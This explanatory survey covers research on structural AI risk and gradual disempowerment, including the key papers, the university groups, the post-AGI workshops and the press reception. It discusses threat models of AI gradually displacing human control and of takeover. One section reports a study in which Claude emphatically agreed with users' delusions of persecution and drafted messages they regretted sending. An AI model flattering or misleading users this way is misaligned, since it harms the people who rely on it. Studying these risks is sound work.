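# Who Studies and Funds Work on Structural AI Risk

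## What is structural AI risk, and who counts as working on it?

Structural AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) harms people by changing incentives and institutions, rather than through a single accident or deliberate misuse. If a self-driving car misreads a junction and crashes, that is an accident. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account is misusing the technology. Structural harm could occur if AI became a cheap substitute for most workers, and employers and governments gradually lost their reasons to train, pay and listen to ordinary people. Most people could end up far worse off, even though nothing had malfunctioned and perhaps nobody had broken a law.

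People who study this possibility work in universities, nonprofits, think tanks and AI companies, and they have no shared name for it. Many belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, nonprofits and funders mainly concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Others are economists, or scholars of technology and inequality who think that community's forecasts are mistaken.

### Accident, misuse and structure

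The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe first stated the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They complained that analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse, which both focus attention on the last link in a causal chain, either the system that failed or the person who abused it. Remedies then target the same link, through ethics guidelines, restrictions on access or more reliable software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a further test, which is whether the danger would fall if one person behaved differently, for example if an engineer were more careful or a criminal less motivated. If it would hardly fall, the cause lies in the situation. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

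Their most ordinary example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but later investigations showed that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineers might have helped somewhat, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

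Institutions made an AI system more dangerous in the Uber case, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe were equally interested in how AI makes institutions more dangerous. If AI helped one state track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear that it could no longer strike back, and so escalate first in a crisis, even if nobody fired an AI weapon. They put labour displacement, monopoly and the erosion of privacy in the same category. Most of the terms researchers now use describe this effect of AI on institutions.

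The category's boundaries are unclear because most real cases mix bad judgement with bad incentives. In the Uber crash, for example, somebody at the company did decide to disable the brake. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The original test doesn't require that reading, because it identifies where a remedy would work and leaves open who is to blame. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the word is often used more broadly, for any risk that arises mainly through feedback loops and cascading failures, whether or not anyone's incentives have changed.

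### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a way of looking at risk but made no forecast. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), arguing that structural change alone could end in catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human labour and decisions. The argument has six claims.

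Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large social systems, such as markets and governments, broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not inherently. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally reserve for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

The second claim is that both explicit and implicit control keep these systems aligned. Explicit control consists of deliberate attempts to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a firm or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the fact that institutions cannot run without human labour and thought, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has yet lived without it. In the paper's example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all work for their own wages, and the customers have money to spend mainly because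 they too can do useful work. Similarly, rulers who need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers have had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

Third, if AI takes over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken. A strike has little force when software can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have few purchases to withhold. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has been around 60% of output for over a century. Fourth, institutions already reward some conduct that is bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.

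The fifth claim is that trouble in one system spreads to others. Firms that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and win rules that favour more automation. Fixing one system can also create a problem in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, citizens come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Finally, if several systems drift in this way at once, people may lose all ability to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case may be unable to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies.

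*Gradual disempowerment*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sketches a plausible sequence in which no AI system needs to deceive or attack anybody. Each early step looks like success to the people who take it. A financial firm, for example, adopts AI traders and does well, so its rivals copy it. Years later, a company board tries to overrule its AI advisers, and the share price collapses because the advisers had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

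The argument rests on mechanisms and historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much influence people have lost so far, though they propose ways to do so, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Much depends on the third claim, which requires both that AI will replace workers more than it assists them and that votes and laws alone will not preserve citizens' influence once the state no longer needs their work. 80,000 Hours lists several objections, including that capable and well-behaved AI systems would help people notice the drift and correct it. The organisation says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is, but it still wants more people to study them.

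### Three neighbouring ideas

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a narrower argument about money, based on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens worse than countries with mixed economies do. A government funded by oil gains little by educating people it does not need to tax. For the same reason, Drago and Laine expect states and firms to lose the incentive to invest in people if they earn their income from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all cognitive work as well as people.

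Oil states offer a rough test of this reasoning, with mixed results. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Norway, a democracy with oil, did better than either. So resource income weakens a government's incentive to look after its people but doesn't determine whether it does. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had built strong institutions before it found oil, and that Gulf rulers paid for welfare partly because they feared revolt. AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that fear. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend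 less on income and more on whether the other checks on rulers would survive automation.

Extreme power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes three routes to it, which may combine: seizing an institution, growing so rich that institutions no longer matter, and interfering with other people's ability to find out what is going on. Part of this subject falls outside structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined it, because an officer who stages a coup with robot soldiers is misusing AI. But the condition that makes such a coup feasible is structural. Plotters have usually needed many people to take part or stand aside, and any of them could refuse. Automated forces would remove much of that obstacle.

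Accumulative AI risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions caused by AI will weaken society until it cannot absorb a shock, leading to catastrophe. These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Several of them are individually misuse, but their combined effect makes them a structural problem. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts accumulative risk with decisive risk, the risk of a single overwhelming event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

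These ideas share causes but describe different outcomes. Accumulative risk ends in collapse after some trigger, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen in full while output grows and crime falls. Disempowerment may also leave no human in charge, not even company owners or heads of state. 80,000 Hours points out that this distinguishes it from extreme power concentration, in which a few people by definition keep control. The same fall in the value of human labour could lead to either result. The intelligence curse describes a mechanism that could contribute to both, since a government that doesn't need its citizens financially is easier for a small group to capture and easier to hand over to machines.

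### "Systemic risk" in European law

Some authors use "systemic risk" as a synonym for structural risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* has "systemic existential risks" in its subtitle. *Governing General Purpose AI*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, treats the concentration of economic and ideological power in a few companies as a systemic risk, along with the adoption of AI faster than society can adapt.

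The phrase has a different, legal meaning in the European Union's AI Act. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", that is, the capabilities of the most advanced models that can do a wide range of tasks. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves this definition unchanged.

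The law therefore starts from what a particular model can do, while structural risk starts from how incentives change once many people use AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), reports that developers of the largest models who follow the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code overlaps slightly with structural risk. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), its longer list of risk types includes societal well-being, with harm to democratic processes among the examples. But a company can have a large "systemic risk" team that does not study structural risk because it spends its time testing whether a model helps to make pathogens.

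### Who counts

The vocabulary is too unsettled to map the field by labels alone, and mapping it by subject alone would be no better. 80,000 Hours notes that a great many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work on concentrated power in general, but very few work on the kind AI might bring about. A workable rule is to sort people into three rings by what they study and what they assume about the future of AI.

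The inner ring consists of people and organisations that have published or paid for work explicitly about these risks. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague is a fairly clear case, because it led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose stated subject is the loss of human influence. A directory listing alone would not be enough. 80,000 Hours, for example, lists the group among organisations where someone might be able to do relevant research, which doesn't show that the group has done any.

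The middle ring holds people who study one mechanism of structural risk, whatever they think of the larger argument. A clear example is the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who in 2018 analysed "worker-replacing technological change", in which machines compete with people across so many tasks that displaced workers have no better job to move into. Kulveit and colleagues base their account of the economy partly on that analysis. Korinek and Stiglitz were writing about income distribution and unemployment, and a reader can accept their economics while doubting that AI would also displace people in culture and the state. The mechanism does have to involve AI, so a competition lawyer would qualify by investigating control over AI models and chips but not by investigating supermarket mergers.

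The outer ring holds people who study power and technology but do not accept the forecasts about advanced AI. One example is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI systems and for criticism of the race to build AGI. Kasirzadeh recounts that in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about existential risk, told CNN that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". If Hinton is right, research like Gebru's lies outside the field. The accumulative hypothesis gives a reason to doubt him, because discrimination, surveillance and the erosion of trust are among the disruptions that Kasirzadeh expects to add up. A simpler reason to include the outer ring is that a company can use AI to gain power over its workers whether or not AGI ever arrives, and scholars who expect no AGI have studied such gains closely.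 Including these scholars reflects the subject of their research and does not imply that they belong to the AI safety community, which some of them have spent years criticising.

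## How did the community form?

The people who study gradual disempowerment found one another mostly through one paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came out in January 2025. Several AI safety researchers had already described parts of the danger, but they worked at different organisations and used different terms. Sixteen months after the paper came out, the subject had its own series of workshops and a few students.

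### Precursors

Paul Christiano was an alignment researcher at OpenAI when he published *What failure looks like* in 2019. He suggested that machine learning would make institutions far better at pursuing what they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, than what people really want, and that humans might slowly lose control of the future as a result. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, proposed an evolutionary mechanism in which companies and armies that hand more work to AI tend to beat their rivals, and the AI systems best at gaining influence spread. Later that year, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, published *TASRA*, which sorts society-wide AI risks by who is accountable for them and includes a category for harms that many people contribute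 to but nobody in particular is responsible for.

Even the phrase is older than the 2025 paper. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. It was part of a collection of catastrophic scenarios that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published for general readers. The 2025 paper went further by treating the economy, culture and the state as one connected problem.

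### Six authors

The six authors worked at several institutions on two continents. Jan Kulveit was at the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. Raymond Douglas was at Telic Research, though his forum profile now lists ACS. Nora Ammann worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit, and at the forecasting platform Metaculus. David Krueger, at the Mila institute in Montreal, and David Duvenaud, at the University of Toronto, were professors of machine learning. Duvenaud had also led a team at Anthropic.

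The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, accepted an eleven-page version of the paper for its July 2025 meeting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave this version a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for a view and need not report experiments, so reviewers could accept it because they thought the argument worth debating among machine-learning researchers, without endorsing the forecast.

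### Reception

The warmest early response came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he said he had been trying for some time, with little success, to make the same case under the name "the Phase 2 problem". In Phase 1, people have to make AI systems do what their developers and users want, and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to stay in control of the future even though AI outcompetes them at nearly everything. Mowshowitz thought the six authors had if anything understated the problem, because they said too little about ordinary people's ability to rebel by force, which is one check on bad rulers.

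The economist Tyler Cowen called it one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". He doubted that humans had ever been in control. He also saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people, since Chinese and American systems were unlikely to cooperate. He thought permanent checks and balances were more likely. Mowshowitz replied that the scenario involves no collusion, because firms and governments that keep a human in charge of each decision lose to those that don't.

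Mowshowitz is right about what the paper says on collusion. But in answering Cowen, he also suggested that the argument needs a seventh assumption beyond its six stated claims, namely that owners will increasingly let their AI systems act alone because closely supervised systems would fall behind. Cowen's optimism seems to depend on owners keeping control, and both writers argued the point from general principles.

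A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety community debates its ideas, raised a related objection under a copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The commenter argued that the problem would be solved by "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that works as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, rather than as an independent agent. That would answer the worry if such systems could keep up with unsupervised rivals, but Mowshowitz denies that they could.

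By May 2025 Douglas had collected the most common counterarguments in a post, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. Some critics expected people with well-behaved AI to copy whatever strategies work for other AI systems, much as small investors can match the market by buying an index fund. Others expected total wealth to grow faster than the human share of it shrinks, or thought that humanity would have every incentive to fix the problem without special effort. Douglas asked for someone to work out the best version of each counterargument and did not try to refute them. He did object to reading the paper as mainly about competition, because regulating competition would then be a full solution, and he thinks some harmful patterns would spread even without competition.

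Forethought, a research nonprofit, invited Douglas to speak at a seminar and interviewed him for its podcast in *Is gradual disempowerment inevitable*. Its team disagreed about how much the problem mattered. One member doubted that people would fail to see the bad outcomes coming, especially with advanced AI to advise them, and suspected that some of the more likely outcomes would be strange but not particularly bad.

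### Three workshops

Four of the six authors, Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, organised a one-day meeting on 14 July 2025, during the week of ICML (Schaeffer, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, 2025). "Post-AGI" describes research on how society would work once AGI exists, and an "equilibrium" here is an arrangement that would last. They had proposed questions in *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), such as whether aligning each AI system to one person would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and what evidence could show which path the world is on.

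Thirteen people spoke at the post-AGI workshop, which the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute supported, according to the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025). There were two keynotes. Joe Carlsmith, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed whether cooperative people can survive competition with agents that care only about replicating and consuming resources. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, proposed the relation between parents and children as a model for living alongside far more powerful beings. Other speakers included several machine-learning researchers, from MIT, Oxford and Peking University among other places. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, compared keeping AI systems in line with the public good to keeping corporations in line with it.

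The closest thing to a debate was over whether technology can make states treat their citizens worse. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe, one of the two political scientists who had defined structural risk in 2019. MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes with other societies, so if a harmless-looking technology gives an advantage to states that neglect their citizens, competition will favour those states. Schaeffer, a machine-learning researcher in the audience, could not decide whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, answered MacInnes with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive if only two states compete. This is a real but narrow qualification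 to MacInnes's argument, because it depends on the number of rivals.

Duvenaud found the historical parallels useful, but wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests would be respected after AGI. He thought the best available plan was to ask AI for advice and hope that property rights survived. He had wanted the workshop to make the lack of a plan obvious, and worried that it would instead give the impression that experts had the problem under control.

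The next meeting took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, overlapping with NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference. Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit organised it with Maria Kostylew and Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who had spoken in July. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a free event for invited applicants. They asked participants to assume that AI would eventually transform society and that people would be able to control or align it, and to consider what should happen next. Their questions included how to redistribute economic power in a politically stable way, and what happens when AI companions and AI art become more compelling than human companions and human art.

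Duvenaud and colleagues published a draft programme with nine speakers. Anton Korinek, whose work on worker-replacing technology had influenced the paper, was to talk about the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who had proposed the accumulative hypothesis, was to talk about human power after AGI. Four of the nine worked for companies that build AI: Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind, Beren Millidge at Zyphra and Ivan Vendrov at Midjourney.

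The organisers reported modest progress. One wrote that nobody had good answers yet, but that participants were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. This organiser learned from Korinek to talk about relative prices, since "lower costs" can mislead. The organiser also credited Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that plans for AI's economic effects, with the point that a global universal basic income would be enormously expensive. A reader objected that even 1% of AI companies' future wealth might be enough. The organiser answered that the claim was about today's economy, and that paying for such a scheme would take massive taxes, massive growth or both.

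Participants disagreed about the assumption that AI would be controllable. Some thought alignment fairly easy and wanted to work on other problems, while others thought it hard and hoped the discussion would persuade people to halt AGI altogether. One attendee complained that there had been little specific, technical discussion of post-AGI economics and politics, mainly because it was nobody's job to think about them.

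Duvenaud also helped announce a third workshop, for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) lists its themes as political economy, the roles AI systems might take on in society, and cultural and moral change. Christiano and Critch, who had both written precursors of the 2025 paper, were on the speaker list. Christiano's title, "A typical, reasonably-good future", suggested a talk close to what Duvenaud had found missing the summer before. Krueger was to talk about how a pause in AGI development would work, although the San Diego meeting had started from the assumption that AGI would arrive and be controllable. The list also included Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve.

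The three lists contain thirty people, leaving out one tentative name, and only Yelizarova appears twice. Nobody from a company that builds AI models gave a talk in July, although the organisers had announced Rif A. Saurous of Google. By December such companies supplied almost half of the draft programme, and by May the organisers were drawing more on people who study states, war and culture. So much turnover could mean that interest is broad, or that few people work on the subject steadily enough to come back with new results. The complaint from San Diego suggests the second explanation. The organisers changed much less than the speakers.

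Related meetings have begun to appear. Beatrice Erkers, who presented two near-future scenarios in July 2025, works for Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. The programme ran a workshop called *After AGI* alongside ICML 2026 in Seoul, on mapping positive futures and spreading the benefits of powerful AI. The workshop started from the optimistic forecasts of three AI company leaders, which is almost the opposite of Duvenaud's starting point.

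### How people join

Douglas's list of projects was also an invitation to newcomers. Douglas thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. Some needed a historian more than a programmer, such as essays on how power shifted in Japan's Meiji Restoration, under the East India Company and during the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. Others would simulate societies of hundreds of AI agents, or design tests that reward AI for working well with people. Douglas most wanted to personally find indicators of how much influence people are losing, but was making no effort to do so.

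He promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and later noted that seven had arrived. Seven is few for an open invitation to a large forum, though some people may have started work without writing to him. The subject can also be hard to grasp. A commenter on the list who had written about remedies for the intelligence curse said they could not form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper.

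80,000 Hours reaches people when they are choosing a career, through its profiles of gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration. In August 2025 it recorded a long podcast interview with Duvenaud, which Robert Wiblin later shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Duvenaud estimated a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. This is his personal judgement and far higher than many of his colleagues would give, but it gave listeners a reason to take the subject seriously.

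At least one established programme, MATS, has offered direct mentoring by pairing new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) thanked Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit as mentors on a MATS project about how people could lose power permanently even if they could still switch every AI system off. Four of the paper's six authors were advising, so a newcomer could learn the argument from the people who had made it, though perhaps with less exposure to its critics.

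Some people come from other professions through a general introductory course on AI safety. Collins, who wrote *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), came across the topic in the weekly discussions of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course. Collins had previously argued for handing more decisions to AI, because statistical predictions often beat human judgement, and now had to reconcile that view with where it might lead. The same course introduced the idea to a researcher who had been studying AI in workplaces, and who wondered in *I started with a workplace question* whether patterns in the findings might be early, small-scale signs of disempowerment. Two accounts are too few to show how many others have taken this route, but both writers brought knowledge that the original authors lacked.

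### Press coverage

Specialist media noticed the paper first. The Decoder, an AI news site, covered it in *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment*. CBS News, a large general news organisation, took up the subject on 19 October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, opened with the digital assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing. The summary under the headline quoted a researcher who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem", and by the next day CBS News had added a video about the "often neglected" scenario.

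So after almost two years of papers and workshops, CBS's editors still expected their audience to be unfamiliar with the idea. Raviv held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds AI reporting, so the article is weaker evidence of spontaneous interest in American newsrooms than the CBS name might suggest.

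## Which university groups study gradual disempowerment?

University research on gradual disempowerment comes mainly from Prague and Toronto, where several people who co-wrote the 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" still work together. David Krueger, a co-author in Montreal, is on leave and runs a campaigning nonprofit. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative model of AI existential risk a year before the paper came out, and a critic in Prague has since argued that her model and the paper's have the same faults.

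### The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague

Jan Kulveit's group, ACS, studies people and AI systems together, because some harms appear only when many of them interact. ACS is part of Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, whose staff also includes a sociologist of science, a mathematical physicist and a specialist in phenomenology. The centre's web page on the group's research, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, lists six contributors, with Kulveit as coordinator, and methods from machine learning and information theory to ecology. Kulveit has a doctorate in physics and, according to MATS's profile *Jan Kulveit*, worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before co-founding ACS.

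In October 2025, ACS Research advertised three kinds of job, with contracts of one or two years. One was for a Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow, who might do economic modelling, theoretical work or historical analysis. The other two were for research on the psychology of language models (the technology behind chatbots), including how ideologies spread between them. Kulveit warned applicants that some of the topics "don't have great feedback loops", so researchers may work for a long time without learning whether they are right.

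One of the group's experiments tested how markets could come to disadvantage people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had language models choose between texts written by people and texts written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The texts were about consumer products and academic papers, and people made the same choices for comparison. The language models mostly favoured the machine-written versions. Kulveit and two other ACS members were among the authors, who warned of "implicit discrimination against humans in general". If AI systems did the buying, a shopkeeper who wrote her own product descriptions might lose sales to one who had a model write them.

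*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, found no detectable tendency for models to favor their own writing over other models' writing. The models seem to have similar preferences, so switching to a different company's model would not help buyers much. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the pattern may not hold for current models.

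### David Duvenaud and the Schwartz Reisman Institute

Duvenaud is an associate professor of computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto and co-chairs its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. The institute began with a 2019 gift from business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. It covers AI and society in general, so gradual disempowerment is only one of its subjects.

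Duvenaud spent most of his career on machine-learning methods and won a best-paper award at NeurIPS in 2018. He now works mainly on "civilizational alignment", the study of what would keep states and institutions serving people once AGI exists. Much of this work traces the political effects of policies that seem good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, for example, he considered what would happen if a universal basic income were most people's only income. People would get richer by persuading the government to pay their own group more, so many would feel forced to become full-time activists. The same resources might also support millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic than humans, and spending those resources on humans could begin to look irresponsible.

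Groups already compete for public money, but the argument's comparison with virtual beings is more speculative because it requires people to accept that software can have moral claims.

Toronto's work overlaps heavily with Prague's. Duvenaud's 2026 CV lists a paper on AI identity written with Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and a study of real chatbot use that ICML accepted for 2026. Douglas gave both ACS and Toronto as affiliations on the chatbot study.

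### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The chatbot study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Only an AI company could supply this data, and the study's other two authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth above nature against their deeper values, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill does not count on its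 own, so a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this sense.

The researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but this does no harm if the doctor acts as the patient would wish.

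Claude models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human raters, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" counts as a match where a person chose "moderate". The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

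| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

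About one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Personal subjects carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some type. The share was less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

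In these conversations, Claude seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed emphatically with suspicions that users raised, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The users then built on the agreement and asked for more. Some went on to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators. Others sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

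In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values. Developers have long used human preferences to train chatbots, so the researchers tested whether such training would discourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a preference model, a program trained to score replies as people would, pick the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

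The more than 500,000 rated conversations covered about a year, up to late 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over that time, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any single cause. New Claude models had appeared shortly before June, but the increase was spread over several months, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

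The study is about individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is about influence over whole economies and states. Sharma and colleagues connect the two through competition. AI will probably work alongside people before it replaces them. If these mixed teams outcompete people working alone, but their output no longer reflects the human members' values, economic and cultural life will drift from human values too. The conversations in the study cannot test this link between individuals and society. They come from one company's product, and the researchers examined each one in isolation, so they could not see whether anyone became more dependent over months. Their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to report it.

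By this study's definition, someone who sees the world accurately and acts on their own values is empowered, even if they have no influence over a government that no longer needs them. The study is good evidence of how chatbots affect some users' judgement, but it doesn't show whether people are losing their influence over institutions, which is the larger worry.

### Montreal, Cambridge, Oxford and Beijing

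David Krueger is an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, an AI research institute there, according to Mila's profile *David Scott Krueger*. He combines research in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, with public advocacy to reduce the risk of human extinction. In 2025 he founded Evitable, which seeks to inform and organise the public against a race to build superintelligence. He took leave from his faculty job for 2026, and Manifund's page *David Krueger* describes him as Evitable's chief executive. For now he works more as a campaigner on these risks than as the head of a university group studying them.

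Krueger also belongs to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, but this personal affiliation does not show that the centre has a project on gradual disempowerment.

Fazl Barez, at Oxford, has asked which AI capabilities would give more power to states and which to citizens, to anticipate how the balance between them might shift. Tianyi Alex Qiu, at Peking University, has studied "culture lock-in", in which AI-generated text influences what people write and so reinforces itself, possibly entrenching particular values. Qiu's research is empirical, while most work on the subject is theoretical, and it is a rare documented example from outside Europe and North America. Both researchers gave seven-minute talks at the July 2025 workshop, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The talks are evidence of interest at each university, but not of a dedicated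 group.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative model

Atoosa Kasirzadeh wrote her paper on accumulative risk at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute listed her there in 2025. She uses systems analysis, a way of studying how the parts of a system affect one another and where people could intervene. Researchers have also used it to study financial crises and climate tipping points.

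Kasirzadeh describes how a small disturbance can become a catastrophe. A fault in one AI model might spread to other systems that rely on it, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. The fault grows if those systems build on the faulty output, or if its effects feed back into the first model. Beyond some threshold, a further small push changes the whole system suddenly.

In the accumulative model, several such disturbances happen at once in different parts of society. Each reduces society's ability to correct problems, so the next is harder to contain. For instance, job losses increase inequality because the gains go mostly to people who can afford to adapt. A government may expand AI surveillance, meet resistance from its citizens and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy further.

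Kasirzadeh illustrates the model with a thought experiment, not a forecast, set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals can break into household devices, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. She calls this the "perfect storm" because each problem might be manageable by itself.

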